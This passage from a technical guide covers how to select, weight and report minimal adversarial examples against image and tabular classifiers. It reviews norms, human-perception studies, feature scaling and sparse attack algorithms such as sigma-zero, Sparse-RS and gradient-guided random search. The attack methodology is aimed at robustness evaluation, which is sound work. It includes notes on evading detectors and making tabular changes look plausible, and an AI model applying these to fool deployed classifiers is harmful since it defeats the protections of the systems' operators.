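Missing D may make little difference. Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2019) show in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* that, when minimizing two positive measures, for any candidate there is a supported candidate that is no worse on one measure and at most about twice as large on the other.

If we divide each measure by D's value, 0.40 for L0/n and 0.25 for L-infinity, and add the results, D scores 1 + 1 = 2. The candidate with the lowest total therefore scores at most 2, so at least one of its ratios must be 1 or less, and neither can exceed 2. Dividing by D's values has the same effect as setting w to 0.385, and B then has the lowest total. B's ratios are 0.25 and 1.2, so it changes a quarter as many values as D, and its largest change is 20% larger.

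Many evaluators would accept that trade-off. But if the threat model limits the peak to 0.25, B is not allowed, and D is the sparsest example left. Bazgan and colleagues also show that the factor of two is essentially the best possible guarantee, so the loss can be much larger with other sets of candidates.

### Using a cap or a weighted maximum

The simplest way to select D is to cap one measure and minimise the other. If the evaluator limits the peak to 0.25 and then minimises L0, only C and D qualify, and D is selected because it has 40 changes and C has 100. Any peak limit from 0.25 up to just under 0.30 gives the same result. Limiting L0 to 40 and minimising the peak also selects D.

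De Weer and colleagues state the general theorem that a cap can reach every Pareto-optimal solution, because it is always enough to set the cap at that solution's own value. Their main reservation is that a badly chosen cap may leave nothing to select. Here, a cap of 0.03 on the peak would exclude every candidate, and a cap above 0.90 would exclude none. Caps can also produce ties, which Ceyhan's version breaks by adding a very small multiple of the capped measure to the objective. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) applies caps on the peak inside three families of L1 attacks, so caps can be used to generate examples as well as to choose among finished ones.

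An evaluator who prefers to keep a weight can replace the sum with a maximum:

M = max(w × L0/n, (1 − w) × L-infinity/R)

The method selects the candidate with the lowest M. At w = 0.3, M is 0.63 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.175 for D, so it selects D.

The weighted maximum can select any Pareto-optimal candidate if w is set so that the candidate's two terms are equal. For D, solving 0.40w = 0.25(1 − w) gives w = 0.385, and both terms are then 0.154. Another candidate could score lower only if it had both fewer changes and a lower peak than D, which is impossible if D is Pareto-optimal.

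Klemenc and Scagliotti also discuss a compromise between the two rules, which raises each measure to a power before adding. Their version first subtracts the best value that each measure can reach. Squaring the terms without that subtraction is already enough to give D a range of its own:

| Rule | C wins | D wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | below 0.224 | never | 0.224 to 0.870 | above 0.870 |
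| Weighted sum of squares | below 0.068 | 0.068 to 0.155 | 0.155 to 0.986 | above 0.986 |
| Weighted maximum | below 0.200 | 0.200 to 0.429 | 0.429 to 0.900 | above 0.900 |

The same weight can select different examples under different rules, so an evaluator who changes the rule has to choose the weight again. At w = 0.1 the plain sum selects C and the sum of squares selects D, while at w = 0.3 the plain sum selects B and the maximum selects D. Squaring gives D a range of weights at which it is selected, but does not guarantee one for every Pareto-optimal candidate.

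The weighted maximum has its own weakness because it ignores the smaller term. At w = 0.3, D's score comes entirely from its peak, so D could change up to 58 values instead of 40 without scoring worse. Frommann therefore adds 0.001 times the weighted sum to the maximum. The addition is too small to affect most comparisons, but it separates candidates that would otherwise tie.

### Raw counts and other divisors

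Using the raw count in place of L0/n changes the result drastically. The score becomes w × L0 + (1 − w) × L-infinity, and the formula for the crossings gives:

- B and C: w = 0.26/(90 + 0.26), or about 0.003
- A and B: w = 0.60/(9 + 0.60), or about 0.06

A now wins at every weight above about 0.06. The three candidates still win in the same order, but B and C win only below that weight. At w = 0.5, A scores 0.95, B 5.15, D 20.1 and C 50.0, so the peak has almost no influence. An evaluator who tried only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would get A every time and might wrongly conclude that the choice hardly depends on the weight. D still never wins, because stretching one axis of the plot leaves it above the line from B to C.

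De Weer and colleagues take the divisors from the solutions themselves, dividing each objective by its value when the other objective is at its minimum. For the four candidates, this means dividing L0 by 100 (its value for C) and L-infinity by 0.90 (its value for A). The switching points move only slightly, to 0.243 and 0.881.

The method suits their purpose, which is to trace a whole front, but removing a losing candidate can change which one is selected. Suppose the evaluator sets w to 0.4, which selects B, and then discards A. B is now the sparsest candidate, so the divisor for L-infinity falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The switching point between C and B rises from 0.243 to 0.491, and C is selected instead. This cannot happen with n and R as the divisors, because neither depends on which candidates are in the list.

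### A procedure for choosing and reporting

The calculations need only the L0 and L-infinity of each candidate, and a spreadsheet can handle them.

1. Plot L0/n against L-infinity/R for every candidate, and remove any that are not Pareto-optimal.
2. Start with the two ends of the plot, the candidate with the fewest changes and the one with the lowest peak. Calculate the weight at which they tie, and check whether any other candidate scores lower there. For A and C that weight is 0.465, and B scores lower.
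3. Repeat the check for each new pair of neighbours, here A with B and B with C, until no candidate scores lower than a tied pair. The remaining ties are the switching points.
4. Mark the Pareto-optimal candidates that never win. If one of them looks like a better compromise than the winner, use a cap or a weighted maximum.
5. Report the selected example with its L0, its L-infinity and the range of weights over which it wins, along with the divisors and the number of candidates compared.

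For the example above, the report might read: "B (10 changes, peak 0.30) has the lowest score of four candidates for w between 0.224 and 0.870, with n = 100 and R = 1." If the chosen weight is close to a switching point, the report should also give the neighbouring candidate. At w = 0.86, B scores 0.128 and A scores 0.135, but raising w above 0.870 would reverse their order.

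## Setting the weight for images and for tables of features

A weight of 0.5 looks neutral, but it is as much a choice as any other value, and the trade-off it sets changes with the number of input values. Choosing a weight means deciding what makes a change costly, and an evaluator can base that decision on any of three grounds:

- What people notice. This matters when a person sees the input and could reject it.
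- What an attacker can reach. Someone who edits an image file can change every pixel as easily as one, so there is little reason to penalise the number of changes. A sticker on a traffic sign, an example that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) give in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, changes a small area a great deal and leaves the rest alone.
- What a detector flags. The detector that Zuo and colleagues built looks for isolated pixels with extreme values, so a high peak is costly against it and many faint changes are not.

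An attacker's circumstances can justify either a high or a low weight on sparsity. If an attacker must forge a document for every altered field in a loan application, a high weight makes sense because it favors altering few fields. A low weight suits an attacker trying to get an image past Zuo and colleagues' detector, who has good reason to keep the largest change small. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) builds such considerations into an attack on tabular data by penalizing the perturbation and imposing constraints, such as keeping certain categories fixed.

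Rearranging the exchange-rate formula turns a judgement about cost into a weight. If one more changed value is worth a fall of Δ in the peak, then:

w = nΔ/(R + nΔ)

For the 100-value input, an evaluator who would accept changing one more value to reduce the perturbation size by 0.02 should set w to 2/3, which selects candidate B.

### What people notice in images

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images that are close under L0, L2 or L-infinity still look like the same thing to people. They recruited 399 people for three online studies, one for each measure. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. These were all originals, all ordinary adversarial examples, or all images altered to mislead people as well as the model.

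In the L0 study, an attack program changed an average of 4.9% of the pixels in each handwritten digit. A member of the team then edited the same digits by hand to mislead people as well, changing 4.5% of the pixels. In the other two studies, programs made both kinds of altered image at the same distance from the original. The table gives the share of labels that participants got right.

| Measure and dataset | Distance | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Altered to mislead people too |
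|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Under every measure, two images at about the same distance from the original could look very different to people. The most striking result was for L0, where changing about 35 of the 784 pixels made nearly everyone misread a digit. Those participants rated their certainty at 4.19 out of 5 on average.

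The L2 and L-infinity results are less relevant to current practice. The L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the limit of 0.5 that Scionis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, and the L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the common limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues also asked people what an image showed rather than whether it looked altered, so their studies test whether people can still recognize the true class after a change, which is a weaker requirement than the change being invisible.

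Large distances can be equally misleading. Sharif and colleagues show two images that a slight shift or rotation turned into adversarial examples. Each still looks much like its original, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 input values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87. Both would therefore score at least 0.87 out of 1 at every weight. Sharif and colleagues warn that combining several measures may not solve the problem. It does not solve it here, because L0 and L-infinity both overstate how much the images appear to have changed.

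### Estimating a weight from visible changes

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to supplying a weight, by measuring the smallest change that people can see. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one brightness step at a time, and stopped when they could just see it. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

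In the cat image, a change to a small rectangle of 288 input values became visible at a median of 35 steps out of 255, and a change to a larger square of 30,603 values became visible at a median of 12. A measure that tracked human vision would give these two changes the same size. The ratios below are calculated from these two medians.

| Measure | Size of the larger square's change relative to the small rectangle's |
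|---|---|
| L0 | 106 times |
| L1 | 36 times |
| L2 | 3.5 times |
| L3 | 1.6 times |
| L-infinity | 0.34 times |

L3 is like L2 but uses cubes and a cube root. It comes closest here, and it was also the best of the measures that Sen and colleagues compared across all their data, but they concluded that no measure in this family matches human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had more success with a learned perceptual distance, which reached a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements.

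The larger square changes an additional 11.3% of the image's 268,203 input values, but its peak is lower by 23/255, or 0.090. The two changes therefore have equal weighted scores when w = 0.090/(0.113 + 0.090), or about 0.44.

Other changes to the same photograph give other weights. When Sen and colleagues altered only the red values of 288 pixels scattered at random, people needed a median of 62 steps to see the change. Pairing that result with the larger square gives a weight of 0.63. When the 288 pixels were around the cat's eyes, people needed 37 steps, which gives a weight of 0.46, although neither L0 nor L-infinity depends on where the changed pixels are.

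For the panda image, no weight makes the score match what people saw. The square became visible at 6 steps, but a change to the whole image became visible only at 9.5. People found these two changes equally hard to see, yet the square has the lower score at every weight because it has both fewer changes and a lower peak. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

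More recent evidence also shows how much the pattern of a change matters. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that interpret images and text, all with a peak limit of 16 steps. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often a viewer would notice the changes unprompted.

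The peak is a better guide within a single attack. In a separate test of one of the four attacks, participants flagged 42% of images at a limit of 16 steps and 27.4% at a limit of 8. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) reports a similar pattern. In that study, 36 people rated image pairs from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for limits up to 8 steps and above 2.5 for limits of 16 and 32.

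An evaluator who sets the weight based on what people notice should therefore test a few viewers on the same images and kind of attack being evaluated. The test will give a range of weights, such as 0.44 to 0.63 for the cat, which may not apply to another photograph.

### Sparsity and smoothness between L1 and L2

Another approach is to look for a measure that already balances the properties an evaluator wants. L1 and L2 belong to a family of measures that raise each change to a power p, and p can take any value between 1 and 2. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied how p affects the structure of a perturbation. They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets, varying p in steps of 0.05. Five were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and four were transformers, which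 relate distant parts of the image to each other.

For each p, the attack's strength was set so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. This made the attacks equally effective, so differences in structure came from p.

Duhme and colleagues did not rely on L0 for their main analysis of sparsity, because they consider very small changes invisible and did not want to count them in full. They used two measures that show how unevenly the total change is spread. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the absolute changes from smallest (c₁) to largest (cₙ) and computes:

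Gini = 1 − 2 × the sum over k of (cₖ/L1) × (n − k + ½)/n

The Hoyer measure compares L1 with L2:

Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2)/(√n − 1)

Hoyer and Gini are both 0 when every value changes by the same amount. When only one of n values changes, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is 1 − 1/n. The table shows both measures for perturbations of the 100-value input.

| Perturbation | L0 | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one change of 0.90 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
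| One change of 0.30, nine of 0.01 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| B: ten changes of 0.30 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| D: 40 changes of 0.25 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| C: 100 changes of 0.04 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike L0, both measures distinguish the two perturbations with ten changes. When all the changes are the same size, Gini is 1 − L0/n, so 1 − Gini can replace L0/n in the weighted score without changing the scores of A, B, C and D. Halving every change leaves both measures the same, so the score still needs its magnitude term.

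Duhme and colleagues also used three measures of smoothness. Two measure how much the perturbation changes when it is blurred or its fine detail is removed, since a smooth pattern changes little. The third measures how well neighbouring pixels predict each pixel's value.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity was highest at about p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best balance was at p between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually higher for transformers. Surprisingly, sparsity did not peak at p = 1, although L1 is the usual substitute for L0. This is partly because Duhme and colleagues used a different attack algorithm at p = 1. When they compared the two algorithms by L0, the one used for other values of p, run at p = 1.01, gave sparser results for most models.

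The best balance also depends on how the measures are weighted. Duhme and colleagues rescaled all five measures to between 0 and 1 and chose the p that maximized the lowest one, which treats a loss of sparsity and a loss of smoothness as equally bad. They collected no human judgements, so the range from 1.3 to 1.5 describes the structure of perturbations, not how visible they are. L3, the measure that best fitted the judgements of Sen and colleagues' viewers, is outside the range of p that Duhme and colleagues tested.

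### Putting the features of a table on one scale

All the input values of an image have the same unit and limits, but a table may contain an age in years, an income in dollars and a yes/no field stored as 0 or 1, so the peak change across them means little. Suppose an attack raises an applicant's age by 8 years, raises the income by $15,000 and changes the yes/no field. The peak is 15,000, and the other two changes do not affect it. If the table instead records income in tens of thousands of dollars, the same income change is 1.5, and the peak is the age change of 8.

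Dividing each change by a typical amount for that feature removes the units. The table below compares two divisors, assuming ages span 80 years with a standard deviation of 16, incomes span $500,000 with a standard deviation of $30,000, and half of all applicants answer yes.

| Change | Divided by the range | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Age, 8 years | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Income, $15,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
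| Yes/no field, 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Dividing by the range makes the age change count more than three times as much as the income change, because a few very high incomes stretch the income range. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two equal, but it also makes changes to a rarely used field count for more. If only 1% of applicants answered yes, the change in the last row would count as about 10 instead of 2.

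He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue for this kind of scaling because people are more likely to notice a change, and a detector is more likely to flag it, when the feature normally varies little.

The yes/no field also causes a problem with L-infinity. After division by the range, changing this field always gives an L-infinity value of 1, the maximum, so every other feature can then change freely without raising it. L1 avoids this because it adds the changes together. Another solution is to apply L-infinity only to the numerical features and use only the sparsity term for the rest.

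### Categories and fixed features

Most attacks need numerical inputs, so researchers usually convert a category such as marital status using one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on would take less space, but He and colleagues avoid it because it creates a false order, in which some marital statuses are further apart than others.

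One-hot encoding distorts L0 in two ways, and an evaluator can avoid both by counting the original features instead of the encoded columns. Switching from one category to another changes two columns, so it counts twice. The extra columns also increase n. In the version of the Adult dataset that *TabAttackBench* uses, 14 features become 105 columns. At w = 0.5, a fall in the peak of 1/105, or about 0.01, is then enough to offset altering one more numerical feature. If the evaluator counted the original features, the peak would have to fall by 1/14, or about 0.07.

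*TabAttackBench* suggests Gower's distance as an alternative for mixed data, as do He and colleagues. Its usual form divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts each changed category as 1, and averages the results over all features.

The way a tool counts changes to categorical features can implicitly weight them. Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that adds a scaled Euclidean distance for numerical features to a count of changed columns for categorical features. AURORA discounts an attack's success when the total distance exceeds a threshold of 2 per categorical feature plus the typical size of the numerical features. They tested it on a model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features.

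The discount worked well against nonsensical inputs. One attack designed for images changed the model's answer for 81.8% of the records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The attack's typical distance was 147, well above the threshold of 4.03, so AURORA discounted its misclassification rate to 0.12%.

However, 4 of the 4.03 came from the two categorical features. A version of the attack that kept the columns valid had a typical distance of 4.0, which corresponds to changing both the network protocol and the connection state. AURORA did not discount this version. An evaluator who finds such a change implausible would need to lower the threshold or count categorical changes more heavily.

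Some features should not change at all. A weight can't guarantee this, because a large enough reduction elsewhere in the score can offset any finite penalty, so the evaluator should exclude these features before the search begins. In an experiment without such exclusions, He and colleagues ran DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the model's answer changes and moves the input just past that point, against a neural network trained on the Adult dataset. Of 6,513 altered records, the attack changed race in 10%, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%.

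The other attacks in that test didn't change these features, but He and colleagues explain that this was because the attacks couldn't switch one-hot categories, and that they had no rule against doing so. DeepFool also produced contradictory records. In COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, it changed an 80-year-old with no previous offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age group as "Greater than 45".

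### Weighting features by importance

The evaluator can also give each feature its own weight. LowProFool, an attack designed for tables, multiplies each change by the feature's importance before measuring the distance, so it tends to alter unimportant features. It bases importance on the strength of a feature's correlation, on the assumption that people look less closely at features with little influence. With importances of 0.6 and 0.1, for example, a change of 0.30 counts as 0.18 in the first feature and 0.03 in the second.

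The same idea fits into both terms of the weighted score. If vᵢ is the importance of feature i and Rᵢ is its range, the score becomes:

S = w × (sum of vᵢ over changed features)/(sum of all vᵢ) + (1 − w) × max(vᵢ|δᵢ|/Rᵢ)/max vᵢ

Suppose a table has three features, with an importance of 3 for income, 2 for savings and 1 for years at the current address. One candidate changes income by 0.2 of its range, and another changes savings and years at the address by 0.2 of theirs. At w = 0.5, the first candidate scores 0.35 and the second scores 0.317, so the evaluator selects the second. Without the importances, the scores would be 0.267 and 0.433, and the evaluator would select the first.

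The results from He and colleagues give little support for using correlation as the measure of importance. On the Diabetes dataset, which has eight medical measurements, LowProFool produced larger changes than DeepFool by every measure of distance they report. In two cases they examine closely, it raised the patient's glucose to 199 and body mass index to 67.1. These two features influence the model most, and both DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed them less. If the evaluator knows which fields a loan officer or a doctor checks, a list of those fields is a better basis for setting the penalty for changing each feature.

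### Where sparsity and proximity conflict

A 2024 study by He and colleagues tested five attacks against three models on five datasets. *TabAttackBench*, a later benchmark from largely the same group, used five attacks, four models and 11 datasets. Both tested the fast gradient sign method; PGD, which repeats a similar step several times; DeepFool; and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The 2024 study also tested LowProFool, and *TabAttackBench* also tested BIM, another repeated version of the fast gradient sign method.

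Both studies measure four properties, and a lower value is better for each:

- Sparsity is the number or share of features changed.
- Proximity is the distance from the original, mainly L2.
- Deviation is a distance that takes account of how features vary together, so raising a person's height while lowering their weight counts for more than raising both.
- Sensitivity is the sum of the changes after dividing each by the feature's standard deviation.

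Sparsity and proximity pull apart in the 2024 results for Diabetes. The table gives averages for attacks on a logistic regression model.

| Attack | Features changed, out of 8 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.00 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| DeepFool | 7.44 | 0.272 | 0.194 |
| LowProFool | 7.44 | 0.755 | 0.523 |
| Fast gradient sign, PGD | 7.44 | 0.784 | 0.300 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack changed every feature but made the smallest changes. With n = 8 and R = 1, its average score is the lowest for weights below 0.39, and DeepFool's is the lowest above that. All five attacks changed nearly every feature, so an evaluator who values sparsity has little to choose from. One likely reason is that He and colleagues tuned the attacks for success and proximity, but not for sparsity.

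Small size and sparsity do not always conflict. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 50 features, *TabAttackBench* found that Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 5% to 28% of the features and also produced examples closer to the originals than attacks that limit the largest change to any one feature. Those attacks typically changed 80% to 100% of the features in numerical datasets.

Failed attacks can distort such averages because a failed attempt may have changed very little. On Adult, with a neural network, Carlini and Wagner's attack had the best sparsity and proximity in the 2024 study, but it fooled the model only 45% of the time, while the others succeeded about 85% of the time. He and colleagues included the failed attempts in the averages. In *TabAttackBench*, the same attack had a distance of zero for logistic regression on one dataset because it changed nothing. An evaluator should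 compare only successful examples, ideally for inputs on which every attack succeeded.

Deviation is the measure closest to what a detector would flag. On Adult, *TabAttackBench* classed nearly all the examples from the peak-limited attacks as outliers, compared with 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 20% to 46% for DeepFool. But the formula in both studies measures a record's distance from its own original, not from the rest of the data. A real detector usually has no access to the original, so the evaluator should run the candidates through the detector itself if possible.

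*TabAttackBench* combines proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity into a single imperceptibility score, with a weight of 0.25 for each. All but sparsity grow with the size of the changes, so magnitude gets three-quarters of the total weight and the number of changed features gets one-quarter.

The way the score combines the properties has a larger effect. *TabAttackBench* uses a harmonic mean so that a weakness in any one property would show. But a harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lowest values, and low values are good in this score, so one excellent result can hide three poor ones. An attack with values of 0.01, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has a harmonic mean of 0.04, while an attack with 0.3 for every property has one of 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.45 and 0.3, which reverses the order.

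Neither study asked people which changes they noticed. *CatBack* (2025), a study of hidden triggers in models for tabular data, lists the lack of an imperceptibility measure for tables among its limitations. For tables, an evaluator can therefore usually justify a weight more easily by what an attacker can change than by what people notice, because the evaluator can find out which fields an applicant fills in and which ones someone verifies.

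### Fixing the weight before the attack

The evaluator should choose the weight before seeing any candidates. With the four candidates from the 100-value example, weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 each select a different minimal example, so someone who wanted to report a single changed value could pick 0.9 afterwards. Choosing early also lets the evaluator tune the attack for the properties that the score measures.

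1. Name the ground for the weight: a viewer, an attacker's access or a detector. If a detector or a rule sets a firm limit, use a cap for that part.
2. Decide what counts as one change, choose the divisors, and exclude any feature that must stay fixed. For a table, set the cost of changing a category and any importance weights at this stage.
3. Estimate how far the peak must fall to justify one more change, as a range. For images, a small viewing test can supply the estimate. For tables, someone who knows the application process can judge what each extra field would cost an attacker.
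4. Convert the estimate and both ends of the range into weights, and write them down with the reason.
5. Run the attack, select an example with the main weight, and repeat the selection across the range.

Suppose the estimate for the 100-value input is 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.005 to 0.05. The estimate gives a weight of 0.67, and the range gives weights from 0.33 to 0.83. B wins at all of these weights, so the uncertainty in the estimate does not affect the choice. If the range extended to 0.10, the highest weight would be 0.91. A would win at that weight, so the evaluator should then report both examples.

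## Finding candidates and removing needless changes

A weighted score can only choose from the adversarial examples that the attacks found. If the attacks had missed candidate B in the 100-value example, the lowest score at w = 0.5 would have been D's 0.325 instead of B's 0.200, and the model would have looked more robust than it is.

The effect can be much larger in practice. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), Pintor, Roli and colleagues ran several attacks on an MNIST classifier trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The table gives the median size of the perturbations each attack found. A dash means they did not test the attack under that measure.

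| Measure | Fast Minimum-Norm | Brendel and Bethge | Fast Adaptive Boundary | Decoupled Direction and Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5 | 94 | – | – |
| L1 | 1.96 | 5.44 | 109.4 | – |
| L2 | 0.94 | 1.61 | 2.97 | 0.79 |
| L-infinity | 0.404 | 0.402 | 0.421 | – |

No attack was best under all four measures. With the Brendel and Bethge attack alone, a typical image would seem to need 94 changed pixels, but five are enough for half of the images.

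### Adjusting the limit, then the perturbation

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) works with all four measures. It keeps a running limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the limit. Before the first success, the attack estimates the distance to the nearest error by dividing the true label's lead over its closest rival by the size of the gradient. After that, it lowers ε by a small percentage when the current example fools the model and raises it by the same percentage when it does not.
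2. Adjust the perturbation. The attack takes a gradient step towards an error, then brings the result back within ε. Under L-infinity it trims every change larger than ε, under L2 it scales the whole perturbation down, and under L0 it keeps only the ε largest changes.

The linear model from the first section multiplies four input values by 3, 2, 2 and 2, and changes its label when the total reaches 2.7. Under L-infinity, the size of the gradient is the sum of the multipliers, so the estimate is 2.7/9 = 0.3. Under L1, it is the largest multiplier, so the estimate is 2.7/3 = 0.9. Both estimates equal the true minimum distances because the model is linear. For a neural network, the estimate is only a starting point, and the attack goes back and forth across the decision boundary in ever smaller steps.

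An attack's results depend on its settings as well as its algorithm. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, FMN and the Brendel and Bethge attack both had a median L0 of 8 when Pintor and colleagues tuned the settings for each image. With the same settings for every image, the median rose to 11 for FMN and 28 for the Brendel and Bethge attack.

### Minimising the number of changes

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack removes needless pixel changes one at a time. It first runs their L2 attack with every pixel free to change, then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributes to the error. It restores the pixel that contributes least, keeps it fixed, and reruns the L2 attack on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last successful adversarial example. Because restored pixels stay fixed, the L0 attack cannot correct an early mistake.

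σ-zero works on all the input values at once. Cinà and colleagues minimise a loss plus a sparsity term, which is the smooth approximation of L0 described earlier divided by the number of input values. The loss is at least 1 while the model returns the true label and 0 once it returns any other. The sparsity term is always below 1. The search therefore concentrates on fooling the model until it succeeds, and then on reducing the number of changes. If a reduction brings back the true label, the loss returns too. This design avoids the separate search for a constant, c, that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs to balance the two goals.

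The smooth approximation alone leaves many tiny nonzero changes, so the examples it gives are not sparse. σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly while the example fools the model, and falls slightly while it does not. When Cinà and colleagues removed this step in a test on a CIFAR-10 model, the median number of changed input values rose from 32 to more than 3,000, out of 3,072.

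On the CIFAR-10 model that was hardest to fool in the main comparison, σ-zero changed a median of 32 input values and FMN changed 52. A version of the Brendel and Bethge attack that starts from an already misclassified image changed 34, but it took about 180 to 230 seconds per image on ImageNet, while σ-zero took 1 to 6.

The σ-zero objective penalises large changes only slightly more than moderate ones. A change of 1 adds only 0.01 more to the approximate count than a change of 0.3, so the attack tends to produce candidates with few changes and a large maximum change.

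### Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and their ensemble

Other sparse attacks fix a limit of k pixels and look for any adversarial example within it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two main approaches.

Sparse-PGD is a gradient-based attack that changes k pixels. It gives each pixel a score that determines whether the pixel is among the k, and alternates between gradient steps on these scores and on the pixels' colours. When progress stalls, it draws a new set of pixels. Its projected and unprojected versions treat the gradient differently.

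Sparse-RS is a random search that needs only the model's outputs. It starts with k random pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. Each new pixel gets a random colour whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1. The attack keeps a swap only if it brings the model closer to an error, and it swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Sparse-AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for this threat model, runs both versions of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. The table shows why all three attacks are necessary. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column is for gradient-guided random search (GRS), an attack that the same paper introduced.

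| Model and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2-robust ResNet-18, 20 pixels | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-robust ResNet-18, 20 pixels | 10.0 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD (sTRADES), 20 pixels | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT transformer, 50 pixels | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

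Each of the three older attacks beats the other two on at least one of these models and is well behind on another. The main reason is that the gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, whereas a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the correlation between the predicted and real effects of adding a pixel. It was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine public robust CIFAR-10 models, and it was negative on the two models trained against sparse-PGD. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient even when the prediction is wrong, while Sparse-RS doesn't use the gradient at all, though it would help on some models, such as the XCiT model.

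### Gradient-guided random search

GRS uses the gradient to suggest swaps but keeps a swap only if it really lowers the loss. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose pixels to add, with a moderate preference for those that the gradient ranks highly. A strong preference would make the search return to a few pixels whose predicted effect is often wrong.
2. Choose pixels to restore, following the gradient more closely because it is often more reliable for pixels that have already changed.
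3. Set each new pixel's red, green and blue values to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
4. Run the model, and keep the swap only if the loss falls. Until the search accepts a swap, do not propose the same pixel again unless too few others remain.

The acceptance rule matters most. When the search accepted every swap, robust accuracy was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 to 24.0 points higher on ImageNet, so the attack failed more often. In the paper's example, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack may change 20 pixels, at least ten of which must be helpful for it to succeed. If the gradient carries no information, a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, while an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

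The main comparison covered 12 CIFAR-10 models, one of them at two pixel limits, and five ImageNet models. In 17 of these 18 settings, GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of the ensemble, and robust accuracy under GRS was at most one point higher than under the whole ensemble. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, the L2-robust ResNet-18 in the table. It was also faster, taking 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 527 to 699 for the ensemble's three members.

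An evaluator who wants the best pool of candidates should still run both GRS and the ensemble. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. On the XCiT model, robust accuracy was 26.4% with GRS alone and 23.4% with both.

σ-zero did poorly in this comparison. It left 19% to 37% of images unbroken on the nine public robust CIFAR-10 models, while GRS left 3% to 12%. Yet when Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS at fixed limits, σ-zero won in 17 of 18 cases. The unit of L0 probably explains much of the difference, because the newer paper counted pixels. Once a pixel's red value has changed, σ-zero still tries to avoid changing its green and blue values, although those changes would add nothing to a pixel count. An evaluator should therefore choose attacks that count changes in the same unit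 as the score.

### What AttackBench found

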